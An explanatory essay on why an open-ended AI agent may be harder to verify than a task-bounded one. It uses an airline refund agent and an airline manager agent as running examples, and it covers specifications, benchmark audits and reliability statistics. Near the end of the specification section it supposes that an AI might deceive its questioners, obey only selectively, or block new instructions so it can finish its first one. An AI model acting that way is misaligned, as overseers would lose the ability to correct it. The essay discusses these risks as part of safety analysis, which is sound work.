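# Why verifying an open-ended AI may be harder than verifying a task-bounded one

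## Task-bounded AI, open-ended AI and what it takes to verify either

Verifying an AI system, in the broad sense, means gaining justified confidence that it is safe. Engineers have long done comparable work for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and they now have to do it for AI agents. These are programs that pursue a goal with limited human direction, taking actions such as searching records, sending messages or moving money. Most current agents run on a general model, which is an AI model that wasn't trained for any single application.

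A common view in AI safety is that how hard an AI is to verify depends heavily on its job. On this view, an agent that does one limited task and stops should be easier to check than one that pursues a broad goal for months and makes its own plans. The view is plausible, and people often state it as if it were obvious, but it combines several claims about specifications, testing, proof and the harm mistakes cause. Some of these claims could be true while others are false.

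### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction grew out of writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of how to make such AI safe, described a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of orders from people, each limited in scope. An order is limited if the AI can complete it with a bounded amount of effort and resources, and if extra effort after that point does not make the result count as any better. "Refund this passenger's 240 euros" is limited because nothing remains to do once the money has arrived. "Make our passengers as satisfied as possible" is open-ended because there is always another complaint to head off, so an AI that took the order literally would never have a reason to stop.

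Yudkowsky contrasted task-directed AGI with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out Bostrom's types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. (Bostrom discusses tool AI, software that does not behave like an agent, separately.) Yudkowsky's task-directed AGI is roughly a genie, with oracles as a special case.

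Bostrom thought that the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one and that each type could more or less imitate the others. He also did not find it obvious which type was safest, since a system that depends on one person's judgement brings its own dangers.

According to the reading-group guide, even an AI with an office job would qualify as a "sovereign," although the word suggests something that rules the world. Something close to such an AI already exists. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) reports that current agents pursue long-term objectives with minimal human intervention, although in most cases a user still launches them and sets the goal.

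The definitions here do not assume superhuman ability. Users give a task-bounded AI jobs of limited scope, each of which it can finish with limited time, effort and resources. An open-ended AI pursues broad, lasting goals, chooses its own intermediate tasks and has no point at which its work is done.

Researchers also use "open-ended" in a different sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose output is both novel and learnable to an observer. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) explains both conditions. Suppose an observer learns to predict the system's output from everything it has produced so far, then stops learning. The output is novel if, however far ahead one looks, some still later output will be harder for that observer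 to predict. It is learnable if an observer who has watched for longer predicts the later output better, which rules out television static. Such a system may have no explicit goal. Sheth and colleagues count an autonomous agent as open-ended only if its output meets both conditions, so an agent could run an airline for a decade by the same methods without qualifying. From here on, "open-ended" describes a system's goal, not the novelty of its output.

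### Two agents at one airline

Two invented agents will serve as the running example. Both work for the same airline and both run on the same general model.

The refund agent handles written refund requests from passengers. It can read the booking, the fare rules and the record of the flight. Each case takes a few minutes and ends when the agent pays up to 500 euros back to the card used to buy the ticket, refuses with a reason, or passes the case to a member of staff. It has no other tools and keeps no memory from one case to the next.

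The manager agent's only instruction is to run and improve the airline's customer business for a year. It can set fares and refund rules, write to customers and suppliers, buy advertising, sign contracts worth up to 50,000 euros, change the website's code, and start other agents and give them work. It keeps notes throughout. The airline's board reads a monthly report and can overrule or dismiss the agent, but nobody approves its decisions one by one. Its appointment ends after a year, but the work will not be finished then, because no state of the business counts as fully improved.

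Someone who expects the manager agent to be harder to verify could be reacting to any of five properties, which the contrast between task-bounded and open-ended tends to run together:

| Property | Refund agent | Manager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the goal: how much the system has to bring about | One settled request | A better customer business |
| Breadth of ability: how many kinds of thing it could do | That of the general model | The same |
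| Autonomy: how much it does without a person's direction or approval | Acts alone up to 500 euros | Acts alone on most decisions |
| Duration: how long it works, and with what memory | Minutes, no memory | A year, with notes |
| Openness of the surroundings: how much in them nobody listed beforehand | Fixed records, plus whatever passengers write | Customers, rivals, suppliers, other software |

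These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four AI systems on scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 4 for autonomy but only a 2 for generality, the paper's term for breadth. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that can only play the board game Go, still gets a 3 for autonomy. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute, because the car does much more without supervision than the chatbot does, over a much narrower range of tasks.

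The car is also an example of a bounded job in very open surroundings. Each trip ends at the kerb, but anything might run into the road before then. Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that Sheth and colleagues describe, is the opposite case, because it keeps generating new challenges for itself but only within the game. How long a system runs is a separate matter. A thermostat may run for twenty years on a goal that fits in one line. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) likewise measures coherence over time and interaction with the environment on separate scales.

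Breadth of ability is probably the property people most easily mistake for open-endedness. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that a system that only answers questions could in theory have very high ability without autonomous planning or long-range goals. It adds that a question-answerer in contact with a persistent world is still a limited kind of agent, whose actions are text. Similarly, the refund agent's model could draft contracts or write software, but it is used to apply fare rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools and environment around it. Because the two airline agents share a model, breadth of ability may make both hard to verify, but it can't explain why one would be harder to verify than the other.

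"Autonomous" also has two senses here. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from, and the mere ability to switch it off does not count as authority. The manager agent is not autonomous by that definition, because the board can still overrule it, but it is highly autonomous in the everyday sense used in the table, because nobody overrules it day to day. The board's authority also makes it less extreme than Yudkowsky's sovereign, which would act with no further steering from anyone.

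### Verification, validation and assurance

Engineers usually use "verification" to mean showing that a system meets its specification, which is narrower than gaining confidence in its safety. A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to judge its behaviour against. Under NASA's guidance, engineers prove compliance with each "shall" statement through a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration. Validation shows that the product serves its intended purpose in its intended environment. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) summarises the traditional distinction as whether the system was built correctly (verification) and whether it was the right system to build (validation).

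Suppose the refund agent's specification requires it to pay money only to the card that bought the ticket. This is a sensible guard against fraud, and engineers could thoroughly verify that the agent follows it. But suppose a travel agency buys a passenger's ticket with its own card, the flight is cancelled, and the agency goes bankrupt. An agent that follows the rule perfectly would pass verification but fail validation, because it would send the passenger's money to the agency's creditors.

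Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, identifies turning people's needs into the machine's specification as an especially difficult step. People describe their needs badly and have never put some of what they care about into words.

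Assurance is the work of giving good reasons for confidence in a system, and it includes verification and validation. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the engineering of safety-critical computer systems, describe it as justifying the claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. They want "rarely" expressed as a number, such as once in a million demands. The process starts with identifying hazards, which are circumstances that carry an unacceptable chance of leading to harm. For the refund agent, these include paying an impostor and showing one passenger's itinerary to another. Engineers change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, write down what the system must do for that to work, and validate that these requirements would make it safe.

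In their account, verification means checking that the specification matches the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that any part of the system no requirement asked for does no harm. Their example of such a part is the unused portion of a software library that engineers install whole to get a few trigonometric functions. A refund agent built on a general model contains far more that no requirement asked for.

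Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, break justified confidence into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A claim might be that the refund agent pays the wrong person no more than once in 100,000 cases. The evidence might be a large batch of test cases without a wrong payment. The argument has to explain why results on those cases should hold for next month's passengers, and this is the part that worries Richard and colleagues. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO military sources, and found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, including that a system's possible behaviour has known bounds and that it will behave tomorrow as it did in the test. They argue that agents weaken all eight, though they mostly inferred this from the properties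 of agents rather than from experiments. They think testers can still support narrower claims, given mature enough methods.

### Why a good record is not enough

The most natural argument for trusting a system, that it has worked so far, has long misled people. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Part of the managers' confidence rested on earlier flights. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the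 erosion was a sign that something was wrong that nobody understood. He compared relying on the earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

A system can also change after it has earned a good record. Shaw recalls the failure of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused damage estimated at more than five billion dollars. By her summary, the company's first analysis was that it had validated the last code release in February and "it has been fine for months". The change that night was to data, which nobody had thought of as part of the system being tested. An agent that keeps notes can have the same problem, because it changes its own data every day.

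Even with no hidden warning signs and no changes, a clean record justifies less confidence than people expect. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. In aviation, engineers also have detailed knowledge of how the system works, and Feynman too held that they cannot have confidence without it. They mostly lack that knowledge for AI systems that learn from data, because the inner workings are opaque even to the developers. Confidence in these systems therefore depends heavily on observed behaviour, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety checks that AI governance demands, warns that people routinely treat the available evidence as more conclusive than it is.

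The points so far apply equally to the refund agent and the manager agent. Both run on the same opaque model, and a first month without mistakes proves little about either.

### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a job, at least when it recognises an ambiguity. It needs only as much power as its tasks require, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Each task is limited in space and time. Describing one job well, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, might be simpler than describing everything that matters to people. He also noted that a powerful system that takes orders tempts the people giving them for as long as they use it, while with a sovereign most of the temptation comes during development.

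He also considered verification. The makers of a sovereign would have to get it right and know that they had, and he thought this alone might be reason enough not to attempt one first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar view of ordinary agents. A tester can compare a document summariser's output with human-written summaries, but has no similar reference for long plans that trade one value off against another.

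1. An open-ended system needs a larger specification. The refund agent's covers one kind of transaction, while the manager agent's has to cover pricing, advertising, privacy, contracts and whatever else the agent decides to take up.
2. Tests say less about an open-ended system. Refund cases arrive by the thousand and resemble one another, and the manager agent's year happens once.
3. An open-ended system's errors are harder to undo or contain. A wrong refund costs at most 500 euros. A wrong pricing strategy may have driven customers to a rival before anyone notices.
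4. Mathematical proofs reach less of an open-ended system. Engineers can state a payment limit exactly, but nobody has an exact description of a travel market.
5. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, has less to stand on when the system picks its own uses and settings.

Therefore, a given degree of justified confidence is harder to reach for an open-ended system than for a task-bounded one.

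The fifth premise depends partly on the others, since specifications, tests and proofs make up much of a safety case. The premises are also comparative, so all of them could be true even if the refund agent were too hard to verify for any serious purpose. The conclusion assumes that both agents require the same level of confidence, which may make the manager agent look easier to verify than it is. Shaw argues that the required confidence should rise as a system becomes more automated and its failures more serious. On both counts, the manager agent would have to meet a higher threshold with weaker evidence.

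The comparison also assumes that the refund agent will keep handling only refunds. Its tools and instructions are narrow, but it runs on a general-purpose model, and its owners may expand its job. Shaw warns of mission creep, in which successful products pick up new responsibilities. An airline that likes its refund agent will soon want it to rebook passengers and hand out vouchers.

Yudkowsky thought that going from a sovereign to a task-directed AGI might turn an impossible problem into one that was still insanely hard. He was thinking of AI with enormous power, so this does not apply directly to an AI that handles an airline's refunds, but his advice on method carries over better. He recommended first listing the problems for the sovereign, then checking which of them the limited system really makes easier, because people who start from the limited system tend to drop problems too early.

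## How much has to be specified

According to the first premise, an open-ended system needs a larger specification than a task-bounded one. More exactly, people handing over a task have to describe how to do it safely, but if they hand over an open-ended role, they have to describe what matters in every situation the role may lead to.

A "larger" specification could be a longer text, or it could require more judgements about what is acceptable, whether or not anyone writes them down. Length, the number of judgements, and how easily an observer can tell whether the system complied can all vary separately. A national tax code is enormous, yet an auditor can check much of it against records. "Treat customers fairly" is short but leaves nearly every question open, and two honest observers can disagree about whether an agent obeyed it. "Never pay out more than 500 euros" is also short, but it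 leaves no doubt about what is allowed, and an observer can check compliance in the payment log.

### Painting all the cars pink

Suppose someone orders a very powerful AI to paint all the cars on Earth pink. People who write about task-directed AGI use this silly example because it is obvious what the order means and when the task is finished.

The AI first needs the right goal. If its makers hold a picture of a pink car up to its camera and tell it to "do this", it receives only a grid of coloured dots. It might think it has been told to make more pink dots, or to get its makers to hold up more pictures.

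The makers also want it to *just* paint the cars. They don't want it to paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car, or to fill outer space with tiny pink cars. It shouldn't substitute cheaper white paint that looks pink under a pink lamp. And it shouldn't build a second AI that paints the cars and then starts a project of its own.

The specification also has to cover side effects. The AI must not run over people who stand between it and a car, or choose a poisonous paint to save money. It should use no more resources than the job needs, and ask before inventing any new technology. It also has to stop when told to, and if it has already released self-copying painting machines, switching off the AI won't stop them. Researchers have looked for general rules that could replace such a list, like keeping the AI's total impact small or allowing only plans that people can safely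 halt partway.

Even a trivial task, then, involves a lot of common sense that nobody would think to state. But only part of the list is about painting cars. The warnings about people, poison, resources and stopping would be much the same for an AI told to run the world's car industry. The number of warnings the makers need depends more on what the AI can do than on how limited its task is. A spraying robot in a car factory needs no clause about self-copying machines because it can only move a nozzle. Similarly, the refund agent's specification can be short partly because the agent has so few tools. An agent with many tools would need a longer specification, even for a limited job.

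### A specification for the refund agent

Realistic refund rules are easy to find. The US Department of Transportation's *Refunds*, a guide for consumers, gives exact thresholds for delays and deadlines. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test for customer-service agents, wrote a policy of about two pages for an imaginary airline. Drawing on both, the refund agent's specification might read:

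1. Pay a full refund if the airline cancelled the flight, or changed it so that the passenger would arrive at least three hours late on a domestic trip or six on an international one, provided the passenger neither travelled nor accepted another flight, a credit or a voucher.
2. Pay a full refund if the passenger bought the ticket at least seven days before departure and cancelled within 24 hours of buying it.
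3. Pay a full refund on an unused ticket that the airline sold as fully refundable.
4. If none of these applies, refuse and tell the passenger why.
5. Pay only what the passenger paid, only to the card that bought the ticket, only once, and never more than 500 euros.
6. Make any payment within seven business days.
7. Reveal nothing about a booking to anyone who has not given its reference number and the passenger's name.
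8. Offer no compensation beyond the refund, and state nothing that is not in the records.
9. Before applying any other clause, pass the case to a member of staff if the refund would exceed 500 euros, if the passenger has flown part of the trip, if a travel agency sold the ticket, or if the records contradict one another.

Engineers can check most of this against logs, and they could write clause 5 as a formula. Clause 9 covers the bankrupt agency described earlier only because someone had already thought of that case and mentioned travel agencies.

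The clauses still rely on unstated judgement. For example, they don't settle whether a passenger has "accepted" a voucher by clicking a button in an email and objecting an hour later. The official guide is also unclear in places. It entitles passengers to a refund of the fee for a service, such as onboard Wi-Fi, that was unavailable "through no fault of the consumer", but somebody has to decide what counts as fault. It also gives two deadlines for refunding tickets bought with cash, 20 calendar days in one answer and 20 business days in another.

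### How such specifications turn out in practice

The imaginary airline in τ-bench gives some idea of how often bounded specifications go wrong. The agent talks to a passenger played by a language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow the airline's policy. Yao and colleagues kept the policy as simple as they could and wrote 50 airline tasks, each meant to have only one correct final database state. They report rewording instructions after trial runs until they were "certain no ambiguities exist".

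In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) later checked each task. They found errors in 24 of the 50, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a passenger complains about a delay but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows the airline to offer a certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, yet the official answer was to send one worth $150. Other errors were in the instructions to the simulated customer, who might be told to pay with "the credit card" despite having two on file. Cuadron and colleagues themselves counted 31 of the 50 airline instructions as lacking enough detail.

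A separate audit reached almost the same total. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty: nine because the official answer conflicted with the policy, eight because the instructions were ambiguous, and eight because of errors in the database or the grading. But the two audits agreed on only 41 tasks. On the other nine, careful reviewers with a two-page policy to consult disagreed about whether the task was sound.

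Most of these faults were in the answers and instructions, not in the policy. They show that people misapply a fairly clear policy to particular cases. This is a milder problem than being unable to write a clear policy, but it still matters for verification, because a tester needs to know the right answer in each case as well as the general rule.

The same benchmark shows that a clause can be easy to check without capturing what was intended. Its grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one. When the right response is to refuse, the expected database is often unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues had already noted that an agent could make the right change without asking for the required confirmation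 and still pass. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which uses the benchmark's successor, finds that scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour diverge on the requests an agent should refuse.

Even narrower tasks have the same problem. Turning a question into a database query is about as bounded as a task can be, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports 263 faulty examples in one collection of such tasks and 76 in another.

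The bounded job still has one advantage, because people can find and repair its faults. Two teams could read all 50 airline tasks, and the 2026 version of the benchmark came with more than 75 corrections, according to the software vendor Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. Nobody could review the manager agent's year this way, because most of its situations don't exist yet.

### What the manager agent's specification would need

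Some of the refund agent's clauses carry over to the manager agent. The 50,000-euro cap on contracts works like the 500-euro cap on refunds, and the rule against revealing bookings can stay as it is. Prohibitions and limits transfer well because they don't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve.

Clauses 1 to 4 sort every request into a few categories, but no similar list exists for when to raise a fare. A rise of 8 per cent on an island route might bring in two million euros a year, but patients on the island might have no other way to reach a hospital. Automated replies might halve the waiting time for customers but eliminate 40 jobs. To specify the right decision in advance, the owners would have to state how much hardship for staff a given gain in convenience for customers would justify. They would also have to state how close the agent may come to breaking consumer law, and how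 much profit they would give up to keep it further from doing so. Few companies have written down anything like this, and their directors would probably disagree if they tried.

Clause 9 has no good counterpart for the manager agent either. When the refund agent is unsure, it passes the case on, and the money stays where it is until someone looks at it. The manager agent has no such neutral option, because leaving fares alone when fuel prices jump is also a pricing decision. If it referred every question its specification didn't settle to the board, the board would end up running the customer business.

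The manager agent also sets the airline's refund rules, so it can rewrite the nine clauses above. Its specification has to describe what makes a set of refund rules good, which is harder to write than the rules themselves.

### Why nobody can fill the gaps in advance

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) start with the idea of a complete contract, which would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete. Even one that looks complete, such as "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars", leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

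They give several reasons why contracts have gaps. Drafters can't foresee everything, and working out and writing down every contingency takes more effort than it is worth. Some things matter to both sides but can't be verified by a court or described unambiguously. Drafters also leave gaps on purpose, when they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a third party decide. Most of these reasons apply equally to a reward function, the scoring rule that tells a learning system how well it is doing. Errors in specifying rewards are therefore, in their words, "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

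This holds for both airline agents, but to different degrees. Refund cases recur, so a clause that takes a lawyer a day to draft may settle thousands of them. When no clause covers a case, a member of staff can fill the gap before any money moves. Many of the manager agent's decisions, however, will come up only once. A clause written for one of them may never apply, and the board may not learn of a gap until it reads the monthly report, after the agent has acted.

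Adding clauses can make an open-ended specification worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom: when only part of a job is measurable, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving. If the airline specified a maximum number of complaints, the manager agent could meet it by making the complaint form hard to find. When a contract leaves out too many important decisions, economists suggest selling the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences. The equivalent for an AI would be to give it everything its owners care about as its own goal, which they were unable to write down.

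Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room with a person hired to do the same. If someone puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, while the person walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because everyone involved understands that breaking one would be wrong and that the mover might lose money or reputation. Adding "avoid vases" to the robot's reward wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase may not matter, unless it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into an AI as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that a robust solution will need AI that can consult such norms for itself.

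### Whether one sentence could be enough

A serious objection to the premise is that the owners may be able to refer to what they want without spelling it out. A human manager's employment contract may fill a few pages, and it contains no formula for weighing customers' interests against those of staff. The airline relies on the manager to understand what the board wants. An AI with the same understanding could work from a single sentence, such as "Do what the board intends, and ask when in doubt". That sentence would cover fares, jobs, contracts and problems nobody has imagined yet, and it is far shorter than the refund agent's nine clauses.

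The essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes this case for very capable systems. It proposes an AI whose only goal is to follow instructions as the person giving them meant them, and to check before doing anything consequential. It compares this AI to a good employee, who wouldn't increase sales of one product by ruining sales of another and who, if asked to set up a European division, would bring back a plan before spending the budget. Nobody has to solve ethics first, because people can settle hard questions as they come up. They can also correct misunderstandings along the way, since "stop" is itself an instruction. The essay estimates that current language models understand what people mean in over 90 per cent of cases, without citing a measurement.

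An AI's owners can use indirect specification, which means telling the AI where to find out what it should do instead of spelling it out. One form is value learning, in which the AI infers what people want from what they do and say. Narrow value learning covers only the wants relevant to a particular job. For example, an AI that handles airline refunds might learn from 10,000 past decisions how staff treat passengers who missed a flight because of a funeral. Ambitious value learning covers everything people care about, accurately enough for an AI to act on it without further guidance. A task-bounded AI needs only the narrow kind. An AI that follows instructions can also avoid the ambitious kind, as long as someone keeps instructing it.

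That last condition creates a problem for the manager agent. If it brings every consequential plan to the board, its year becomes a series of approved tasks, and it is easier to verify largely because it is less open-ended. If it seldom asks, it depends on its own reading of what the board wants, including what the board means by "consequential". An agent that interpreted instructions correctly 90 per cent of the time would misread 100 of the 1,000 it acted on. The board is also several people, and if the finance director wants higher margins while the chair wants goodwill, the board may have no single intention until they have argued it out.

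A constitution is a longer version of the same idea. In AI development, it is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model or judge its output. It can be short compared with the range of behaviour it covers. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies ambiguity in such rules as a central obstacle. Legal systems deal with ambiguity through methods such as giving judges principles of interpretation and having agencies write more detailed rules. The paper finds that current AI alignment methods lack an equivalent. It tests simple versions of both methods and reports promising initial results.

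*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a working procedure of this kind. Models from different companies judge real conversations by the same constitution. When they disagree, an AI system finds the passage responsible and drafts a correction for a person to review. Each round writes down a ruling that had been left unstated, so a constitution that starts short tends to grow. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models from the same family share biases and may all read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

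Defenders of the premise can answer that a short text only moves the content into the model's interpretation of it. In practice, "what the board intends" means whatever the model has learned to take it to mean, so that interpretation is the real specification. Nobody wrote it, and because the model is opaque, engineers have to check it mainly by observing how the model behaves.

This answer is correct but incomplete, because it also applies to the refund agent, which relies on the same learned reading to decide whether a passenger "accepted" a voucher. The checking is also partly reusable. Both agents run on one general model, so evidence about how it reads ordinary instructions applies to both of them and to many other agents. If developers have tested that reading on a very large number of everyday cases, much of the manager agent's specification takes almost no extra work. For example,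 few people would now warn a general model about the vase.

Somebody still has to decide the disputed cases. In everyday cases, nearly everyone agrees on the right reading, so a tester can check the agent's against it. On the island fares or the 40 jobs, competent directors of the same airline would give different answers, so the tester has no agreed answer to check against. The refund agent meets disputed cases too, such as the funeral, but its owners can decide them beforehand or send them to a person, which makes the refund slower. Disputed cases make up a much larger part of the manager agent's work. The premise therefore holds if it is about how many judgements somebody has to make and how easily anyone can check them, but not if it is about the length of the text.

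A model can also understand an instruction and not act on it. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* lists this among the problems its proposal leaves open. An AI might obey in some domains but not in others, or deceive the people who question it. It might also take instruction-following to an extreme and stop people from giving new instructions so that it can finish carrying out the first. A test of whether the model knows what the board means would not detect any of these problems.

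## How many failure-free tests a safety claim needs

The second premise is that tests provide less evidence about an open-ended system than about a task-bounded one. Part of the reason is that, for some agents, justifying a claim such as "the agent pays the wrong person no more than once in 100,000 cases" would take more tests than anyone can run.

This section assumes that testers know which situations the agent will meet and how often, and that they can always tell whether it acted correctly. Real testers often know neither, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, but the required number of failure-free tests is hard to reach even without these problems.

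### What a failure probability measures

Engineers describe a system's future use by its operational profile, which gives the probability of each demand that the system will meet. For the refund agent, one demand is one refund request. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible demands:

failure probability = sum of (probability of the demand) × (1 if the system fails on it, 0 if it doesn't)

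This version assumes that the system always responds to the same demand in the same way. Language models can respond differently each time, so for the airline agents the 1 or 0 becomes a probability of failing on that demand. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model each safety-related prompt 100 times. Even at the least random setting, about 5.5 per cent of the answers were failures, and a tester who tried each prompt only three times could easily have missed many of them.

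Suppose 80 per cent of refund requests concern cancelled flights, 19 per cent concern delays, and 1 per cent concern tickets bought through travel agencies. The agent gets 1 in 10,000 of the cancellations wrong, 1 in 1,000 of the delays and 1 in 10 of the agency tickets. Its failure probability is then 0.00008 + 0.00019 + 0.001, or about 1.3 in 1,000, and most of that comes from agency tickets, the rarest kind of request. At an airline that sells half its tickets through agencies, the same agent would fail on about 50 in 1,000 requests.

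The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. In E. N. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's example, removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

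The right test cases also depend on the purpose of the testing. Testers looking for faults should pick strange and difficult requests, but to estimate a failure probability they should draw requests at the frequencies of real use, or correct for the difference afterwards. Zhao compares fault-finding to driving practice, where the instructor has the learner repeat whatever they do badly, and estimation to the driving test. The counts below are for estimation.

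### The rule of three

Suppose the agent's failure probability is p and the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that an agent this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

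The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small failure probability p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So the number of failure-free tests, n, has to be about 3/p. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. They need about 300,000 to claim less than one failure in 100,000 demands, and about 3 million to claim less than one in a million. For 99 per cent confidence, n has to be about 4.6/p.

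"95 per cent confidence" means that an agent with a failure probability of p or more would have at most a one in twenty chance of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure probability below p.

If one test fails, the testers need about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. They would usually rather repair the agent, but the repaired agent is a different system, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

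A low observed failure rate isn't enough either. Zhao imagines a customer-service agent that should give seriously wrong answers in fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing disputes. Its estimated rate from testing is 1.8 per cent, but the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence bound is 2.9 per cent. The owner should not accept the agent on that evidence, even though its true rate may well be low enough.

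### Why testing alone can't certify an aircraft

Commercial aircraft should be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected during the whole working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of no more than about one such failure per billion flight hours.

The rule of thumb that a system with n failure-free hours has about even odds of another n goes back to the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini. A simple calculation shows where such odds come from. If someone knows nothing about a system and considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n clean trials, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over one half. The chance that the next 10n are clean is only about 1 in 11. A clean record therefore supports only a low-confidence forecast over a period about as long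 as the record itself.

To support a claim about a billion hours, then, engineers would have to run the system for about that long, or 115,000 years. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. They would expect to wait 114,155 years for one failure if they tested ten copies at once, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

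Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to less than 0.1 per cent after six. But the remaining faults rarely caused failures. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the standard for aircraft, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

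Another approach is to run several programs and use the majority output. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a million. But programs written separately often fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

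### What prior grounds for confidence add

Regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record justifies it. Engineers' knowledge of the design and code gives them reason to believe, before they run any tests, that the system has few or no faults.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such grounds with test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which states how likely the engineer considers each possible failure probability. Few engineers can honestly supply one. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the conservative method needs only one or two beliefs that the engineer can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this system has no faults". The engineer then uses the least favourable prior distribution that fits those beliefs.

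Suppose the engineer wants to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 per cent right at that limit, because an unacceptable system that only just misses the target is the one most likely to pass the tests. A faultless system always passes. After n clean tests, the engineer's confidence is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

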